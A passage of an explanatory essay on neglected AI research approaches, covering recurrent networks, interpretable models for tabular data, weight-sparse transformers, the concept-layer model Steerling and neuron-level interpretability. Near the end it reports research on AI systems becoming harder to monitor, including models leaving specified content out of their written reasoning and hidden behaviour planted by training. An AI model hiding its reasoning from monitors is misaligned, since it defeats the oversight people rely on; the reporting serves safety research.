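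Mamba's designers also limited its use of the GPU's slow main memory. Their program keeps the states in the small, fast memory on the chip, never writes the full set to main memory, and recalculates them during backpropagation. *Mamba meets crack segmentation* (2024) reports that Mamba processed text five times as fast as transformers.

By late 2025, several companies had released language models with recurrent layers, nearly always combined with some attention layers. A recurrent layer compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size, so it may lose an exact phrase or number that attention could retrieve. But the fixed size saves memory when the model is in use, because an attention layer must store information about every earlier word. If three out of four layers are recurrent, the model stores only a quarter as much of this information as it would with attention in every layer.

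IBM's Granite 4.0 models have nine Mamba layers for each attention layer, and IBM reported that they needed over 70% less memory than comparable transformers for long inputs and many simultaneous users. Nvidia reported that its Nemotron Nano 2 wrote long answers up to six times as fast as a transformer of similar size, with equal or better accuracy. The Chinese company Moonshot made the most informative comparison by training a mixed model and a pure attention model in the same way. The mixed model, Kimi Linear, scored higher and generated text up to six times as fast with very long inputs.

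### What separates the two cases

Recurrent networks returned about six years after transformers displaced them, on the same kind of chip that had put them at a disadvantage. The parallel scan, one of the techniques they relied on, was decades old, and researchers were already applying it to simple recurrent networks in 2018, a year after the transformer appeared. The networks that returned had a different design, which cannot compute some things the older networks could and usually needs attention layers beside it.

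Recurrent networks had also been the best method for language and speech, so researchers knew they were worth fixing, and they understood why the networks were slow well enough to see a possible fix. Capsules had been the best method only on small images, and later tests revealed problems with the routing that was supposed to improve them.

That still doesn't show that capsules will never work. Sabour and colleagues' comparison with speech recognition implied a wait of about ten years, and capsules have had nine. Neural networks looked no better in 1978, nine years after *Perceptrons*, and an observer then could not have told from the lack of results alone whether they would return. A routing method that beats equal shares on ordinary photographs, by a margin that grows with network size, would be a more useful sign for capsules.

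## Interpretable models for tables of data

Slow software makes it hard to know how good capsule networks could be. This is rarely a problem with tables of data, such as a bank's loan records, where each row is a person or thing and each column is a fact about it. An ordinary computer can train most models on a whole table. Researchers have therefore compared interpretable models with other models on dozens of tables, and the results show fairly well how far behind the interpretable ones are.

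### Three kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order, so the first rule that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this example, which predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
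2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

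If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are over two trillion ways to make a list of five rules from 300 candidates, so the program rules out many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of people wrong, for a total of 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already get 36% of people wrong, every list that begins with them will score at least 0.38, and the program can skip them all. CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that no better one exists.

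A scoring system adds up points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), gives one that estimates the risk of an arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older.

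| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 19-year-old man with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a risk of 50%. The rule list predicts an arrest for the same man. Although the two models cover different periods, the score shows that this prediction is little better than a coin toss. A 19-year-old woman with the same record also scores 1, but the rule list predicts no arrest for her. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats men and women differently, and can object.

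Each risk in the table is the sigmoid function applied to the score minus 1. A scoring system is therefore a single unit of the kind used in the networks of the 1980s, with whole-number weights that a person can add up without a computer. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand. The program RiskSLIM chose the points in this one from data, penalizing each extra item.

An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

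total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In an invented model of loan default, the starting value b is −1.5. One applicant's debts equal 60% of income, where the curve for debt has a height of +0.9. Ten years of credit history contribute −0.6, and one missed payment contributes +0.7. The total is −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a risk of 38%. If the curve for missed payments is at 0 when none are missed, the applicant's risk without the missed payment would have been 23%.

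An additive model cannot compute exclusive-or, whatever the shape of its curves, for the same reason that a one-layer perceptron cannot. Some versions therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that additive models are easy to read only if they are simple enough, and that they become hard to interpret when there are more than two possible answers.

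### The case against black boxes

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like these for decisions that can seriously harm people. The usual alternative is a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, plus a second model that explains it. She objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box.

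Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions on bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS scores. Because their model used race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might be using only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Secrecy also causes practical problems. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

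She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On the Broward County records, the rule lists made by Angelino and colleagues did as well as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Angelino and colleagues also found that their lists predicted 66.5% of cases correctly and COMPAS 66.0%. But Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so beating it doesn't show that a short list can match a complicated model.

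Rudin also cites a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Her group entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes. In her earlier project on electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

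### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from the fact that very different models often fit a table about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε

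If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why the set is often large. Suppose 100 people have identical records and police later arrest 60 of them. Every model has to make the same prediction for all 100, so even the best, however complicated, gets 40 wrong. A complicated model may also mistake chance differences between people for real patterns. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those are nearly as good as the best.

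According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument for expecting a good simple model holds only if a table's outcomes are noisy enough and simple functions can come close to the complicated ones. So interpretable models should do well at predicting what people will do and worse at predicting precise physical measurements.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

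For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and tested 16 kinds of model on them. The main interpretable entry was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can include terms for pairs of inputs. Its main competitors were boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person can read one small tree but not the sum of hundreds.

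The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and gives an untuned random forest 1,000. These are the ratings after the team had tried up to 200 settings for each model and combined the best:

| Model | Rating | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

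A difference of 240 points means EBM should beat LightGBM on about one table in five. With default settings the two scored almost the same, 1202 and 1206, so LightGBM's lead came from tuning and combining. But CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, reached 1432 without tuning.

Ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, and EBM lost many comparisons by tiny margins. In the first five rows below, the score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two rows give typical errors, so lower is better.

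| Table | Rows | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| German loan applicants | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Borrowers in difficulty | 150,000 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Staff access rights at Amazon | 32,769 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| Noise from wing sections (decibels) | 1,503 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
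| Diamond prices (dollars) | 53,940 | 612 | 519 | 510 |

The last column slightly exaggerates the gap, because the winner was chosen using the test results, but the pattern still mostly fits the argument about noise. EBM did nearly as well as the best model on health and credit, where much depends on chance, and much worse on wing noise, a physical measurement that depends on how air speed, angle and other inputs combine. The number of rows mattered much less. EBM almost matched the best model on 150,000 borrowers and had nearly twice its error on 1,503 wing measurements.

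On the Amazon table, a plain linear model scored 0.851 and beat EBM, although it is also additive. So part of EBM's shortfall there must come from how it handles the table's inputs, which are all categories, and not from being additive.

Since then the leading models have improved. TabPFN is a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a real table and a new row as input, like a chatbot's prompt, it makes a prediction without changing its weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the latest version won about 80% of its comparisons with tuned boosted trees on TabArena, and that it works on tables of up to a million rows. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 tables of loan defaults, the kind of data on which interpretable models do best.

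The margins are still modest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores across 49 tables of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a third kind of boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual gain from such networks at two to four percentage points of accuracy. The networks don't always win. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small tables about diabetes and heart disease but lost on two large sets of intensive care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other.

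These comparisons are with boosted trees, which were already ahead of EBM in 2025, so the gap between additive models and the leading models has probably grown. A difference of two percentage points would matter to a large lender, because it means 2,000 more correct predictions per 100,000 applicants. A court might reasonably accept the same loss of accuracy in exchange for a score that a defendant can check.

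Some researchers now use the new networks to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pre-trained network that produces the curves of an additive model in one step. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a pre-trained network to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should include.

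### How neglected these models are

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Rudin adds that universities train researchers in deep learning instead, and that the standard software offers little help. But she also mentions a huge number of papers on interpretable models, many of which never use the word "interpretable". Medicine also has hundreds of scoring systems, so "neglected" describes how fashionable interpretable models are in machine learning research better than how much they are used.

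One obstacle was that finding the best short rule list is computationally hard. Older programs therefore took shortcuts, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where five would do. A few researchers largely solved this problem for tables of moderate size with better algorithms, without the large budgets of Cyc or the Fifth Generation project.

The other obstacle is commercial. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but hardly anyone would pay for each use of a list of three rules. Research grants won't change that. Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least force them to try building one.

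### What a short model can hide

People can misread even a very small model. Angelino and colleagues warn that nobody should base policy on their rule lists, because the lists make predictions and do not identify causes. Similar inputs make the problem worse. If two columns of a table are identical, weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 3 and −1. Someone reading the second pair of weights would conclude that a higher value in the second column lowers the risk.

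A short model can also be unfair in ways you can't see by reading it. The Broward County rule list never mentions race, yet Angelino and colleagues found that both it and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrests much more often for Black people than for white people. Detecting this requires records of what happened to each group, but the list makes it easier to trace the problem to a particular rule, such as the one about prior offences.

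### Pixels and words

All three kinds of model need columns that already mean something, such as age or debt, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. A single layer of learned weights is an additive model of the pixels, and it did far worse than LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. Nearly equal performance on loan records is therefore weak evidence of nearly equal performance on images.

Rudin accepts that images need a different kind of interpretability. Her group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so the reader can see which parts were matched but not why. Language poses a related difficulty, because a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of everything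 after it, and a model with a separate curve for each word can't represent that.

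## Language models built to be interpretable

Interpretable models for tabular data use columns whose meanings people already know. A language model must learn useful quantities, which it stores in the outputs of its hidden units, usually called neurons. If people knew what each neuron represented and how the neurons affected one another, they could check a language model much as they check a scoring system.

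### Why an ordinary language model is hard to read

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the billions of weights in a trained model as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Each neuron connects to thousands of others, so tracing an output backwards soon leads to most of the network. Many neurons also seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

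The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three topics. It could use the values (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. To detect cars, a later unit multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. The total is about 1 for a text about cars and about −0.5 for a text about cats or law, so the unit can easily distinguish cars from the other two topics. But someone who looks only at the first neuron and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about cars or law.

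Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate these patterns into a longer list of separate concepts, so the explanation depends partly on the second network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

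### A transformer made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent tangled connections from forming during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which is the same as having no connection. The program started with all the weights in use. After every training step, it kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

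The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, it looked for the smallest set of neurons and other parts (a "circuit") that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network was using it.

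One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The whole circuit has nine connections and works like this:

1. One neuron switches on at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention unit uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.
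4. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested from the average number of opening brackets per token (a word or fragment of code). In a list of 20 tokens, for example, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05. A list within a list has two, so at the same length it averages 0.1, and a threshold of 0.075 separates them. But a nested list of 40 tokens also averages 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Predicting an unknown fault is better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description of a neuron. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

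The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team left out other parts that have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in larger models to produce enormous circuits, which people could probably read only with the help of other AI systems.

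A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests whether people can explain single weights. It applies the same procedure to sparse and ordinary models, which guards against the dead salmon problem. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the test, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models.

The drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to Hooker's hardware lottery. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. The surviving weights of a sparse model are scattered among zeros, so the chip must either use its slower circuits or spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Training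 adds more computation because the program has to calculate a correction for every weight, including the zeros, before it can decide which ones to keep.

Gao and colleagues think that special chips would reduce the penalty but not remove it, since any chip needs extra wiring to fetch scattered weights one at a time. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly the size of AlexNet. But widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its readability.

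Sparse models might also help people understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with a translator between them at every layer. When the team changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. A readable copy would be valuable even if it were too slow to use as a product.

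### Routing words through named concepts

The company Guide Labs built a much larger model by making only the last step readable. It announced the eight-billion-weight model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and described it fully in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words and can produce several at once. Most of it is an ordinary transformer. Before the output, however, a concept layer splits the transformer's result into three parts, so that the score of each possible next word is

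score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each named concept adds to a word's score its strength, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its weight for that word. For the word "risk", suppose investing has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5, so it adds 1.2. Cooking has a strength of 0.1 and a weight of −0.5, so it adds −0.05. If the unnamed concepts add 0.6 and the remainder adds 0.15, the score is 1.9. This is an additive model like those for tables, with concepts in place of columns.

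A user can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model. When someone asked Steerling whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address" were also among the top five.

Researchers had proposed models with a concept layer by 2020, but training one requires text labeled with concepts, and nobody had enough of it. Progress in ordinary language models removed that constraint. Guide Labs used language models to list more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller program to label about 11 billion passages. People labeling one passage a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 92,000 person-years, compared with the 2,000 person-years that Liu estimated for Cyc.

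The labels apply to whole passages, so Steerling has to learn which words express a concept. If it gives three words in a passage probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of expressing "shopping", the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78

Training compares this figure with the passage's label. The unnamed concepts have no labels, but Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that some are easy to recognise, such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages.

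In a blind test, eight people rated how well each concept's name fit the words associated with that concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72. The test covered only 34 concepts. Guide Labs also reports that about 88% of Steerling's scoring passes through the concept layer, but this includes the unnamed concepts. In the example above, the same measure would be 92%, although named concepts supply only 61%.

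The concepts in *Steerling-8B* affect its decisions, because their contributions add up to the score for a word. A commenter in a forum discussion had objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect. A more serious worry is that a concept's strength may carry information unrelated to its name. Guide Labs calls this concept leakage and tries to limit it by using the correct labels in place of the model's own estimates for part of the training. The layers below the concepts are still an ordinary transformer, so a reader can see that "Risk and Danger" favoured a word but not how the model decided that the concept was relevant. Rudin's bird-recognition network has the same limitation.

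Steerling scores within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Those models also differ from Steerling in data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs also trained small models on the same data with and without the layer, and found that it slightly reduced performance, by an amount that did not grow with computing power. Larger models did better on Guide Labs' measures of readability, although results for individual models varied a lot.

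Guide Labs acknowledges that the scaling curve for its interpretable models looks steeper than it really is. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling, so it handicaps small models more than large ones. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest scaling experiment, and its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that Guide Labs' best formula predicted from those experiments.

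### What a cost penalty means in years

Suppose an interpretable design needs k times as much computing power as an ordinary one for equal performance, and the computing power available to both grows g times a year. With today's budget, the interpretable model performs as well as an ordinary model with 1/k of that budget. Ordinary models had that much t years ago, where gᵗ = k, so the interpretable design trails by

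t = ln k / ln g

For k = 100 and g = 4, this is 4.61 / 1.39, or about 3.3 years.

| Penalty (k) | Years behind if computing doubles each year | Years behind if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Waiting does not close the gap. If computing power quadruples every year, both designs have 256 times as much after four years. With k still at 100, the interpretable design then matches an ordinary model that uses 2.56 times today's computing power, while ordinary models use 256 times. The interpretable design is still 3.3 years behind. If growth slows, the same penalty means a longer delay.

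Only a better design or a steeper scaling curve can close the gap. A new training method that cut the penalty from 100 to 10 would immediately halve the delay. A steeper curve would take longer to help. If the penalty halved with every tenfold increase in computing, it would take 6.6 such increases to fall from 100 to 1. With computing growing fourfold a year, each increase would take 1.7 years, so the interpretable design would catch up in about 11 years. By these standards, Steerling's design is far more promising than the weight-sparse one, but it makes much less of the model readable.

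The calculation assumes equal budgets, which is unrealistic for a neglected approach. If the interpretable design also gets a thousandth of its rival's computing power, the effective penalty rises from 100-fold to 100,000-fold, and the delay at fourfold annual growth rises from 3.3 years to 8.3. More money could remove the extra five years, but the original 3.3-year delay would remain.

Companies seldom publish what they spend on a single line of research, so the difference in budgets is hard to establish. Six people wrote the weight-sparse paper. Steerling's training took 7.6 × 10²² operations, which an H100 running at 40% of its top speed would complete in about 53,000 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $160,000, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the labelling. On the same assumptions, the most expensive model it was compared with would have cost about $2.6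 million, though all the models in that comparison are small.

Training a weight-sparse model to match an ordinary model trained with as much computing as Steerling would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, or $16 million to $160 million. That is less than Liu's estimate for Cyc, but it would be a poor use of money today because nobody has shown that such a model stays readable at that size. Smaller experiments on training methods would make more sense first.

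### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

If ordinary networks are readable, there is much less reason to accept these penalties. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they are readable in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it.

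Part of the new evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer contained almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

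On this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it arbitrary. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He credits the improvement to better tools and newer models, but acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes.

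Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by studying how neurons affect the output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Bible. For both questions, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

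Knowing what single neurons do is not enough to follow a whole calculation. If 90% of neurons are readable and a calculation depends on ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten are readable is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real calculations may use many more. However, Goodfire's team reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that a model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the model that were active for each token raised its loss by just 2.9%.

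That result came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron stays readable, a person has more of them to read in a larger model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

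Neurons are already somewhat useful for checking models. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that further training had put into a model.

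Such methods are increasingly needed because an easier one is becoming less reliable. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another's written reasoning as well as its actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), finds that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected.

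*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although sustaining this over tens of thousands of words is difficult. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results do not show how often models do it in ordinary use.

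A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its steps must do the calculation in its neurons. Reconstructing the steps from those neurons and predicting where the model will go wrong would be a much harder test of Cammarata's view than naming the neurons one by one. Gao and colleagues passed a test like this with their bracket circuit, but only for a very simple task in a model built to be easy to interpret.

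## What the cases share and how far the precedent reaches

Neural networks looked about as limited in 1970 as readable language models do today, and they later became the dominant approach to AI. But other approaches looked limited and remained limited, so a fair comparison has to include them.

### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Why it lost support | Binding constraint | Better with more data and computing? | Early practical use | Who carried on | Outcome |
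|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1969–1986 | No way to train hidden layers | An idea, then people to try it | Nobody tested this | Filters for modems and antennas | Scattered researchers, mostly outside AI | Revived |
| Neural networks, mid-1990s to 2012 | Hard to train, and rivals were as accurate | Computing power and labelled data | Yes | Reading cheques | A few small groups | Took over the field |
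| Cyc | Forecasts kept slipping | Probably its own limits | No public results | Searching databases | One company | Far from its goal |
| Fifth Generation | Few people used the results | Probably its own limits | Speed rose; little evidence otherwise | Very little | A few universities | Ended |
| Statistical speech recognition | Experts thought it unpromising | Digital text and computing power | Yes | Dictation | IBM's group | Displaced hand-written rules |
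| Capsule networks | Slow, and weak on larger pictures | Probably the routing method | Not on larger pictures | None of note | A few small groups | Open |
| Recurrent networks | Transformers did better | A form that trains in parallel | Yes, but less than transformers | Speech and language | Many researchers | Returned in mixed models |

Most of these approaches had some practical use and people who kept working on them, so neither is much of a sign of later success. Cyc had paying customers and a loyal staff for decades. The column on data and computing separates the cases better. Speech recognition, recurrent networks and the neural networks of the 1990s all improved with more data and computing power, and all three eventually did well. Nobody published a curve showing that kind of improvement for Cyc.

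An approach also benefited if other people were already producing what it needed for their own reasons. Video game players paid for GPUs, and Web users supplied the photographs. Cyc needed common-sense knowledge in written form, which nobody else was producing.

These patterns are easier to see in hindsight. In 1983 Elaine Rich would probably have written "its own limits" in the row for neural networks, because she believed that researchers had already tried them properly. Before 1986 there was no curve, so anyone relying on this sign would have missed the first revival.

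With so few cases, a sign can also fit by luck. Excluding capsule networks, whose outcome is still open, there are six cases, and coin tosses would match all six outcomes one time in 64. Someone who checks fifty unrelated signs, each no better than a coin toss, has a 54% chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly. The curve is more believable than most signs because there is a reason for it to work. If errors fall as computing power grows, and computing power is getting cheaper, errors will probably keep falling for a while. The curve still needs testing on cases that weren't used to find it.

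### How today's interpretable models compare

In 2000, neural networks were getting better with size, had a commercial product in the cheque reader, could count on faster processors and had a few committed laboratories, but they had no clear lead over support vector machines. Today's interpretable models show some of the same signs:

| Sign | Rule lists and additive models | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling |
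|---|---|---|---|
| Catches up with its rivals as data and computing grow | No, the gap has probably widened | Not shown | Not shown; the concept layer's cost stays about the same |
| Comes close to the favoured method on real tasks | Yes, on some loan and health records | No | Yes, among models of similar size |
| Needs something that others are already producing | No | Faster chips, but these help its rivals too | Labelled text, which language models now supply |
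| Has people committed to it | Yes | A small group | One company |

Steerling shows the most signs and weight-sparse transformers the fewest, although less of Steerling is readable.

The top row shows the biggest difference from the history of neural networks. Cheaper computing gradually favoured neural networks over support vector machines, but it does not close a gap caused by a fixed cost penalty. However, neural networks competed on performance alone, whereas an interpretable model can be worth having even if it continues to perform slightly worse.

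### Why one famous revival is weak evidence

People cite neural networks as a precedent because the approach recovered from neglect. Few historians study the approaches that researchers dropped for good, and applicants rarely mention them in grant proposals.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a funder expects 1 neglected approach in 20 to succeed, and holds that belief as firmly as someone who has watched 20 cases. A simple way to update it is

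estimate = (1 + new successes) / (20 + new cases)

Counting the revival of neural networks raises the estimate from 5% (1 in 20) to 9.5% (2 in 21). Counting five failures as well lowers it to 7.7% (2 in 26).

Even 9.5% is too high, because this calculation treats neural networks as a random pick from all neglected approaches. If there are 100 such approaches and each has a 1% chance of coming back, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each has a 10% chance, at least one is almost certain to come back. So learning that one came back favours the higher rate by only 1.6 to 1. If someone had picked one approach at random and that one had come back, the evidence would favour the higher rate by 10 to 1.

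Nobody has a full list of neglected approaches to AI and what became of them. The closest substitute is research on "Sleeping Beauties", scientific papers that are ignored for years and then suddenly cited. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) scored 22 million papers on how strongly they fit this pattern. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For every year in between, they took the shortfall below the line, divided it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) and added up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the eleventh scores 90. If it had received two citations in each of the nine years before its peak, it would score 36.

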